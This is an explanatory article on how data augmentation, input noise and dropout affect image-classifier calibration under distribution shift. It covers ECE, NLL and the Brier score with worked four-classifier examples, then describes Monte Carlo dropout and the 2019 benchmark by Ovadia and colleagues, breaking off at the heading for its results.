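# How data augmentation, input noise and dropout change the calibration of image classifiers under distribution shift

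## Confidence, calibration and shifted test images

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse". It also outputs a probability for that class, which larger systems can use to decide when to rely on the classifier. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detection network outputs a low probability. A medical system should likewise pass the patient to a doctor when its output probability is low. Both uses work only if errors are frequent at low probabilities and rare at high ones. Often the probabilities don't match the error rates this way, and the mismatch usually grows when the pictures look different from those the network was trained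 on.

Engineers can lower a classifier's error rate with little extra computation by altering the training images, adding noise to them, or switching off parts of the network at random during training. The effect of these methods on the classifier's predicted probabilities is much less obvious.

### From raw outputs to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, which practitioners call a logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

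$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a photo produces the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class, is 84.4%.

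Softmax turns any logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so the 84.4% is not necessarily a reliable estimate of the chance that the prediction is correct. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction as "cat" but raises the confidence to 98%. Two networks can therefore make the same mistakes on the same images and have very different confidence.

### What calibration means

Take a weather forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on 100 different days. If it rains on about 80 of them, the forecaster is calibrated. If it rains on only 60, the forecaster is overconfident, and if it rains on 95, underconfident. Guo and colleagues define calibration for classifiers in the same way: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols,

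$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. This condition looks only at the top class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also state a stricter one, under which the probabilities of all the other classes must be right too, but like most researchers they work with the top-class version.

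Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. A single forecast of an 80% chance of rain can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, since it either rains or it doesn't. Calibration also differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* about classifiers that output the overall class frequencies for every image.

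Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and draw a bar for each bin. The horizontal axis shows confidence, and the height of each bar shows the share of predictions in that bin that were correct. For a calibrated classifier, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. If the predictions in the last bin have an average confidence of 95% but only 80% of them are correct, the bar stops 15 points short of the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Bars that rise above the diagonal indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a handful of images.

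### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

A 2005 study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues repeated the check on the networks of 2017 and got a different result. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet, then a modern design. LeNet's accuracy roughly matched its confidence in each bin. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

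Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the quantity that training minimises, which is large when the true class gets a low probability. Once a big network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training continues to lower the NLL on them by raising the network's confidence. Accuracy on new images does not rise to match. In one CIFAR-100 run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the test NLL got worse, which suggests that error and the quality of the probabilities can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have shown causation.

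This is now partly out of date. Minderer and colleagues found that newer architectures, such as vision transformers, were among the best calibrated. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

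Guo and colleagues also proposed a remedy that is still the standard baseline. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers all confidences and a temperature below 1 raises them. With $T = 2$, the cat photo above gets 63% for cat, 23% for dog and 14% for horse. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the error rate stays the same. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images the network did not train on. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, adjusting this one parameter cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

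Guo and colleagues assumed, however, that the training images, the images used to fit $T$ and the test images all come from the same source. If a network is slightly overconfident on clear photos and much more overconfident on foggy ones, no single temperature can be right for both. Ovadia and colleagues found this kind of failure when they fitted the temperature on ordinary images. The ECE was low on mildly altered images but rose steeply as the alterations got stronger.

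### Shifted images and unknown classes

A test image can differ from the training images in two ways. Under covariate shift, it shows a familiar class with an unfamiliar appearance. The distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, while the relation between image and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the image shows a class the classifier never learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. A vision system running at night receives images of familiar categories in unfamiliar light, and a system that never learned the category "bicycle" may receive an image of a bicycle.

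When an image belongs to a class the classifier doesn't know, every prediction is wrong, so the lower the confidence the better, as *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) notes. When the class is known but the image is shifted, confidence should fall in step with accuracy. If a classifier still labels 70% of blurred cat and dog photos correctly, for example, its calibrated confidence on them is 70%. A method that lowered all confidences would score very well on unknown classes but could leave the classifier badly underconfident on the blurred photos.

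Papers differ on whether "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers shifted images of known classes, images of new classes, or both. Ovadia and colleagues use it for both. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) focuses on detecting new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting such classes, goes further and counts shifted images of known classes as *in*-distribution. *Navigating Noise* (2023), by Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, does nearly the reverse, using "OOD" for blurred, snowy or otherwise altered images of known classes. It therefore helps to check the test images before comparing OOD results across papers. Most of the evidence on how augmentation, noise and dropout affect calibration comes from shifted images of known classes, whatever the papers call them.

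### The corruption benchmarks

To measure behaviour under shift, researchers need altered images whose true labels they still know. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made such images by applying distortion programs to ordinary test images. They created ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C. The benchmark has fifteen types of distortion in four groups, plus one extra type per group set aside for tuning.

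| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each type comes at five strengths, so the main set contains 75 different corruptions. They range from distortions that may be barely noticeable to ones that can ruin the image. Some of the programs also vary the distortion from image to image, for example by giving each photo a different fog pattern.

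Papers differ in which corruption types they use. Ovadia and colleagues tested on 16 types, which gives 80 combinations of type and strength, and Ferianc and colleagues averaged over 19 types, which gives 95. An average ECE from one paper is therefore not directly comparable with an average from another, even when both are labelled "CIFAR-10 with corruptions".

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that networks should not train on the benchmark's test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier handles distortions it has not seen before. Training on one distortion may not help much with others, either. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs. They allow ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as distortions outside the benchmark. Adding Gaussian noise to training images is an awkward case because Gaussian noise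 is one of the fifteen test corruptions. Any gain on that part of the test may come only from having trained on the same type of noise.

A newer criticism is that the corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to some models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a huge collection of web images and easily found pictures with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression. A good score from a model trained on such a collection could mean that it copes well with new distortions, or just that it has already trained on these. The criticism applies much less to a small network trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 photos.

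### Augmentation, noise and dropout in one training batch

At each training step, the program takes a batch of labelled images (256 in the experiments of Ferianc and colleagues), runs them through the network, compares the resulting probabilities with the labels and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Weak augmentation, input noise and training-only dropout each act at a particular point in this step, without changing the labels.

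**Weak augmentation** crops each image at a random position and flips some left to right before they enter the network. A cat in the centre facing left may become a cat slightly off-centre facing right, still with the label "cat". The crop and flip are usually different the next time the same photo comes up, so the network rarely gets the same pixels twice.

**Input noise** adds a separate random value to every pixel, $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Ferianc and colleagues used an automatic search to choose $\sigma$ between 0.0001 and 0.1. At the bottom of that range the noise is far too faint for a person to see, so a network described as "trained with input noise" may have been trained on practically clean images.

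**Training-only dropout** acts inside the network and leaves the images unchanged. At each training step, it sets a new random selection of units to zero. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced the method, dropped half of the units for each training image to stop any unit from becoming useful only in combination with particular others. At test time all the units are on and the network makes one prediction, which takes little computation and approximates the average over the many thinned-out networks from training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropping random units at test time and averages the probabilities from many passes. The two methods can give different confidence for the same image, so results for one may not hold for the other.

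Data augmentation, input noise and dropout all make the training images harder to fit perfectly, so they should delay the stage at which training does little except raise confidence. If Guo and colleagues are right about where overconfidence comes from, this may improve calibration. But that argument concerns images like the training images. On foggy or blurred ones, a method could raise accuracy from 60% to 68% and average confidence from 70% to 85%. The error rate would fall by 8 points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 10 points to 17. Only experiments can show how often methods that lower error also make confidence trustworthy on shifted images.

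## What ECE and NLL each measure: a worked comparison

Papers on calibration mostly report ECE and NLL. Lower is better for both, and a classifier that always puts 100% on the right class scores zero on both. But a change in training can lower one and raise the other, even without measurement error. The example below uses four made-up classifiers and is small enough to check by hand.

### The two formulas

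ECE uses the same bins as a reliability diagram. With $n$ test predictions in $M$ bins, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $B_m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence there. Bins with more predictions count for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of this difference, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

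NLL needs no bins. For each test image $x_i$, it takes the probability the classifier gave to the true class $y_i$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An image adds 0.11 to the average NLL if the classifier gave its true class a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, 2.30 at 10% and 4.61 at 1%. Each tenfold drop in that probability adds another 2.30, without limit. The scale also depends on the number of classes. A classifier that gives all classes the same probability has an NLL of 2.30 with 10 classes, 4.61 with 100 and 5.30 with 200, so NLLs from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

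NLL is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Suppose the true chance of rain is 75%. A forecaster who announces 75% has an expected NLL of 0.56. An overconfident forecast of 90% raises it to 0.65, and an underconfident forecast of 60% raises it to 0.61.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who predicts a town's overall frequency of rain every day gets an ECE of zero, the same as one who predicts the true chance of rain for each day.

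### Four classifiers

This example uses a test set with ten equally common classes and a classifier that gives its predicted class the same confidence $c$ on every image. It splits the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. The classifier is right on a share $a$ of the images. When it is wrong, each of the other nine classes is equally likely to be the true one.

All predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is just the gap between $c$ and $a$. A correct prediction contributes $-\ln c$ to the NLL and a wrong one contributes $-\ln\frac{1-c}{9}$, which gives

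$$\text{NLL} = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln\frac{1-c}{9}$$

Classifier A has a confidence of 70% and is right 60% of the time. B has a confidence of 90% and is right 75% of the time. C makes the same predictions as B but with a confidence of 99%. D assigns a probability of 10% to each of the ten classes and picks one at random.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.60 \times 0.357 + 0.40 \times 3.40 = 0.21 + 1.36 = 1.57\\
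\text{B:}\quad & 0.75 \times 0.105 + 0.25 \times 4.50 = 0.08 + 1.12 = 1.20\\
\text{C:}\quad & 0.75 \times 0.010 + 0.25 \times 6.80 = 0.01 + 1.70 = 1.71\\
\text{D:}\quad & 0.10 \times 2.303 + 0.90 \times 2.303 = 0.23 + 2.07 = 2.30
\end{aligned}$$

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| B | 75% | 90% | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| C | 75% | 99% | 0.24 | 1.71 |
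| D | 10% | 10% | 0 | 2.30 |

D has the best ECE of the four but is useless. The comparison between A and B is more realistic. B makes far fewer mistakes than A and has a lower NLL, but its ECE is 50% higher. If B were A's network retrained with a better augmentation, a researcher looking only at ECE would conclude that the augmentation had made the probabilities worse, while one looking only at NLL would conclude the opposite.

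### Splitting NLL into calibration and refinement

The disagreement has a simple cause: NLL depends on how many mistakes a classifier makes as well as on its calibration. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed how to separate the two for any strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of classes. Collect all the images that get the same predicted probabilities $p$, and let $q$ be the actual class frequencies among them. For NLL the split is then

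$$\text{NLL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}\Bigr]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Bigr]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

The calibration term is zero only if the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The refinement term is the loss that remains after perfect recalibration, which replaces every prediction $p$ with the matching actual frequency $q$.

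In the constructed example, $q$ puts $a$ on the predicted class and $\frac{1-a}{9}$ on each of the others. For B this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{calibration:}\quad & 0.75\ln\tfrac{0.75}{0.90} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.10} = -0.137 + 0.229 = 0.092\\
\text{refinement:}\quad & -0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{9} = 0.216 + 0.896 = 1.112
\end{aligned}$$

The same sums for the other classifiers give:

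| Classifier | Calibration term | Refinement term | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.09 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.71 |
| D | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

From A to B, the calibration term gets worse by 0.07, consistent with the higher ECE. The refinement term improves by 0.44, so the NLL still falls.

B and C differ only in confidence, so they have the same refinement term, and temperature scaling can make them identical. Dividing B's logits by 4/3 lowers its confidence from 90% to 75%, and dividing C's by about 2.06 also brings its confidence to 75%. Both then have an NLL of 1.11. A's NLL is 1.55 after its own recalibration, and D's stays at 2.30. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that, in general, the best recalibration removes the whole calibration term and leaves the refinement term unchanged.

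If the engineer has labelled images from the same source as the test images, calibration is easy to fix after training, and only refinement matters. Under shift there are often no such images, and much of the calibration term can then stay in the loss.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, used the split to follow a network during training. After each epoch, they fitted a temperature, took the remaining NLL as an estimate of refinement, and counted the reduction as calibration error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two reached their minimums at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest NLL was a compromise between them. This fits Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run, in which test error kept falling while test NLL rose.

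Bröcker also splits the refinement term into the uncertainty of the task, which is 2.30 for ten balanced classes, minus the resolution, which measures how much information the predictions carry about the true class. Resolution is 0.75 for A, 1.19 for B and C, and zero for D. He warns that a better-informed forecaster can still get a worse score if its probabilities are unreliable enough. For example, C's predictions carry more information than A's, but its NLL is higher.

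Suppose B's accuracy stays at 75% while its confidence rises from 75%. Its ECE becomes worse than A's once confidence passes 85%, but its NLL becomes worse than A's only once confidence passes about 98%. Between these thresholds, the two measures rank A and B in opposite orders. Confidence in this range is not unusual for ordinary networks.

Above that range, the NLL climbs steeply. From B to C, confidence and ECE both rise by 9 points, with ECE going from 0.15 to 0.24, while NLL rises from 1.20 to 1.71. The misclassified quarter of the images contributes 1.70 of C's 1.71. At a confidence of 99.9%, the ECE would be 0.249 and the NLL 2.28. At 99.99%, the ECE would be almost the same, but the NLL would reach 2.85, worse than D's random guessing. For a classifier with 75% accuracy, overconfidence can't raise the ECE above 0.25, but it can increase the NLL without limit.

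### Mean confidence minus accuracy

Real classifiers have many different confidences, but ECE still has a close link to two very simple numbers, the mean confidence and the accuracy over the whole test set. A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, so

$$\text{ECE} \;\geq\; \Bigl|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| \;=\; \bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

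The two sides are equal when the classifier is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. If it is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the gaps partly cancel on the right-hand side but not in the ECE.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove the same bound in a different form in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. They multiply the average confidence on wrong predictions by the error rate. They then subtract the accuracy times the average shortfall from 100% confidence on correct predictions. The result equals mean confidence minus accuracy.

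In practice, ECE is often close to the bound. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested many training methods on data with real-world shifts, such as photos from new locations. It computed a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute value and therefore equals accuracy minus mean confidence, whatever the bins. The size of the signed ECE was usually very close to the ordinary ECE, because most models were either overconfident on nearly all their predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them. A reader can therefore often estimate a model's ECE from its accuracy and mean confidence alone, and the sign of the difference shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average.

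For a classifier that is overconfident in every bin, both before and after a shift, subtracting one equality from the other gives

$$\text{rise in ECE} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in mean confidence}$$

Suppose a classifier has 95% accuracy and 97% mean confidence on clean images, but 70% accuracy and 88% mean confidence on blurred ones. Accuracy falls by 25 points and confidence by only 9, so ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.18. An augmentation can reduce this rise by limiting the drop in accuracy or by lowering confidence further.

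Confidence usually carries some information about the shift. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) tried to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Mean confidence alone was an unreliable estimate, but the change in mean confidence from the old data to the new was informative across several kinds of shift.

Measuring the fall in accuracy can't replace measuring calibration, though. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied language models that grade answers, but their proofs are general. They construct two shifted datasets with identical scores and an identical change in accuracy, yet the same model has a calibration error of 0 on one and 0.5 on the other. On the second dataset, high-scoring answers are usually wrong and low-scoring answers are usually right, but the average score and the accuracy are the same as on the first.

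For an underconfident classifier, ECE is accuracy minus confidence, so it can fall simply because accuracy falls. For example, a classifier might have an accuracy of 70% and a confidence of 50% on clean images. If noise lowers its accuracy to 50% but its confidence only to 45%, its ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.05. In the ten-class setting used above, its NLL rises from 1.35 to 1.80. The calibration term of the NLL also shrinks, from 0.08 to 0.01, but the refinement term grows from 1.27 to 1.79.

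If stronger noise lowered accuracy further to 25% and confidence to 40%, the ECE would rise to 0.15 and the classifier would be overconfident. A method that makes a network underconfident on clean images can therefore have a low ECE at one corruption strength and a high ECE at the next. Readers need the ECE on clean images and the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy to tell whether the classifier has adapted to the noise or its confidence just happened to match its accuracy at that strength.

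### What binning hides

The choice of bins has not mattered so far because each constructed classifier had only one confidence. When confidences vary, it can change the ECE. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have 81% confidence and are right 71% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 99% of the time. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two halves fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.10.

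*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon et al., 2019) warns that this kind of cancellation makes it hard to know whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration, although it may rarely bring a very badly calibrated model's ECE all the way to zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the true ECE, which compares confidence and accuracy at every exact confidence level, from its binned estimate.

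The same cancellation can occur between corruption types. If a network is overconfident by 10 points on fog and underconfident by 10 points on brightened images, the two ECEs average 0.10. The ECE of the pooled images can be zero if the two sets of predictions fall into the same bins in equal numbers.

Narrower bins reduce cancellation but hold fewer images, so chance produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, the number of correct ones will differ from 80 by about 3 on average. The measured ECE will therefore be around 0.03, although the true value is zero. With 10,000 predictions, it falls to about 0.003.

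Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, analysed this bias and checked it on simulated models whose true calibration they knew. Measured ECE was too high on small test sets, and test set size affected it more for well-calibrated models than for poorly calibrated ones. Small test sets therefore tend to hide improvements in calibration. In some experiments on real networks, recalibration even appeared to make calibration worse when measured with the usual estimators. The problem is milder on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, than on a small medical dataset.

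Equal-width bins also divide predictions unevenly. Nixon and colleagues point out that, because networks are usually very confident, one or two of the highest bins contribute most of the ECE while many others are almost empty. They recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions instead. In their tests on CIFAR-10, this made the ranking of recalibration methods depend much less on the number of bins. The introductory paper *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) also describes measures that avoid bins, for example by smoothing over neighbouring confidences.

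*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, no method can guarantee accurate estimates from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes progress by treating calibration error as the loss that recalibration can remove. The method fits a recalibration function on part of the test data and measures the improvement on the rest. A poor fit can only lower the estimate on average, so the method tends to underestimate calibration error. It can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

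To test it, they needed data with a known calibration error, so they took the predictions of real classifiers and drew new labels from a model of how often those predictions were right. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same points, as binned ECE does, overestimated the calibration error in 69% to 98% of the trials. The versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. However, ECE with equally filled bins was statistically tied with the standard V-ECE in the size of its errors. The data were also tabular, not images, and many of the classifiers were already well calibrated. The results therefore don't justify discarding the binned ECEs in older image papers, though they are a reason to distrust differences of a fraction of a point.

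### The classes ECE ignores

ECE measures the calibration of only the predicted class's probability. Suppose classifier B's confidence were 75%, equal to its accuracy, and each class had one lookalike that accounted for all the mistakes. For example, whenever the classifier wrongly predicted "cat", the true class would be "dog". The classifier still spreads the remaining 25% evenly over the other nine classes, so "dog" gets less than 3% when it should get 25%. The ECE is zero, but the NLL is 1.11, of which 0.55 is now calibration error because the other classes' probabilities are wrong. A single temperature couldn't fix this because it can't shift probability specifically towards "dog".

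The probabilities a classifier gives to classes below its top prediction may not matter for a system that only decides whether to accept that prediction. But as Nixon and colleagues point out, the second or third most likely disease can be important to a doctor.

The choice of calibration measure can change how much a method appears to help. Histogram binning is a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out images, so it corrects almost exactly what ECE measures. In one ImageNet experiment, it cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015 (78%), but the calibration error measured separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181 (19%).

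The disagreement also affects how models rank against each other. Nixon and colleagues trained ten models per dataset and ranked them with many variants of calibration error, which differed in binning, the classes they covered and how they averaged the gaps. A rank correlation of 1 means that two variants rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The average correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.11 to 0.35 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. All ten models for a dataset had the same architecture, which probably made them hard to tell apart, but many papers on augmentation and dropout compare models that are just as similar.

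### Tiny probabilities and the Brier score

NLL avoids the binning problems but, as Ovadia and colleagues note, is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If a model gives even one image's true class a probability of zero, the NLL of the whole test set is infinite. Researchers therefore often set a minimum probability, such as the one millionth used by Afrin and Shihab, which limits the contribution of a single prediction to 13.8. If one image in a hundred hits that minimum, those images add 0.14 to the NLL, more than B's entire calibration term.

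NLL's heavy penalty for confident mistakes may be right for a system in which such mistakes are dangerous. But it also means that a handful of images can decide a comparison, and some of them may have the wrong label in the test set. NLL heavily penalises a classifier that gives 99.99% probability to the true class of a mislabelled photo, even though the prediction is correct.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule without this problem. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so no image can contribute more than 2. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that it needs no bins and covers all the classes. Like NLL, however, it mixes calibration with refinement. The four classifiers score 0.63 (A), 0.46 (B), 0.49 (C) and 0.90 (D). B is still the best, but C now beats A, although its NLL is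 worse. Two proper scoring rules can therefore rank a pair of classifiers differently when one makes fewer mistakes but is more overconfident. Some papers, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which would make these values ten times smaller.

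## Dropout at test time: the 2019 benchmark of uncertainty under shift

Monte Carlo dropout needs no special training. The engineer trains a network with ordinary dropout and changes only the way it makes predictions. For each test image, the program takes four steps:

1. Switch off a random selection of units. Researchers call this selection a mask.
2. Run the image through the thinned network and record the probability of every class.
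3. Repeat with a new random mask each time, for a total of $T$ passes.
4. Average the probabilities class by class, and predict the class with the highest average.

In symbols, if pass $t$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(t)}$, the final probability is

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k^{(t)}$$

Suppose three passes on a blurred photo give these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
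|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Pass 2 | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Pass 3 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | 60% | 36% | 4% |

The confidences of the three passes are 90%, 80% and 75%, or 82% on average. The averaged prediction is "cat" with a confidence of only 60%, because pass 2 put most of its probability on a different class. On a clear photo, all three passes might predict "cat", with confidences of 97%, 94% and 94%. The averaged prediction then has a confidence of 95%, the same as the average confidence of the passes. In general,

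$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \;\leq\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k p_k^{(t)}$$

and the two sides are equal only if the same class comes top in every pass. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where the passes disagree about the class and leaves it alone where they agree.

Averaging the predictions also improves the NLL. If the blurred photo shows a dog, the three passes have NLLs of 2.53, 0.22 and 1.61, which average 1.45, while the averaged prediction has an NLL of 1.02. The averaged prediction's NLL can never be higher than the average NLL of the passes. But these comparisons are with the random passes, and Monte Carlo dropout is not guaranteed to beat the usual alternative, which is one pass through the full network.

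A deep ensemble averages probabilities in the same way, but over several complete networks, each trained from different random starting weights. This multiplies the compute needed for both training and prediction.

### The Bayesian argument and its critics

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian prediction averages over all of them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The posterior distribution describes how plausible each setting is, given the training data $D$. For a neural network this average is far too expensive to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it with a limited number of weight settings $\omega_t$:

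$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\,p(\omega \mid D)\,d\omega \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that ordinary dropout training already provides such weight settings. They showed that training with dropout and weight decay fits a distribution over networks with randomly dropped units to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. Under this interpretation, each random pass uses a draw from an approximate posterior over the weights, and the spread between passes reflects uncertainty about those weights.

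They illustrated this with LeNet, trained on handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. They gave it 12 progressively rotated images of a "1". The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Over 100 random passes on an image in the middle of the series, the output for a class could vary across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single ordinary prediction on such an image can be highly confident and doesn't show this spread.

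The main objection is that the spread of the dropout distribution doesn't shrink with more evidence, as a posterior's should. Someone who has seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses should be much surer that a coin is fair than someone who has seen 5 in 10. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the average loss stays the same and the engineer fixes the dropout rate in advance. They call this example "somewhat contrived". In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the weight decay shrinks as the dataset grows, so duplicates would change the weights a little, but still not the dropout rate.

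One reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that it doesn't guarantee the result will be close to exact Bayesian inference.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to the shape of the distribution that dropout gives over a model's weights. Dropout can only set weights to zero or leave them at their trained values, so a model with 10 weights has 1,024 possible versions. In their small regression example, none of these versions matched the true model, so the true model got a probability of zero. The masks also determine where the versions lie, regardless of how much uncertainty the data imply.

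These are good reasons not to treat the spread between passes as a literal posterior. But even if the passes approximate the posterior poorly, their averaged probabilities can still match the error rates, and an experiment can test whether they do.

### How the benchmark worked

Ovadia and colleagues ran that experiment on shifted data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, both with weak augmentation. They then tested each method on the clean test images and on 80 corrupted versions of them. The methods included:

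- the plain network, with one prediction per image
- temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-out images
- Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes, which on CIFAR-10 applied dropout before every convolutional and dense layer except at the input
- last-layer dropout, which drops only the activations that feed the last layer
- deep ensembles of ten networks

Last-layer dropout takes much less computation than full dropout because most of the network runs once and only the last layer is repeated. Full dropout with 128 passes takes about 128 times the computation of a single prediction.

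On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues used an automatic search to find the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate that gave the highest log-likelihood on 10,000 clean held-out images. They chose log-likelihood over accuracy because it is a proper scoring rule. They did not run the search on ImageNet, which may have put dropout at a disadvantage there.

### Results on corrupted images

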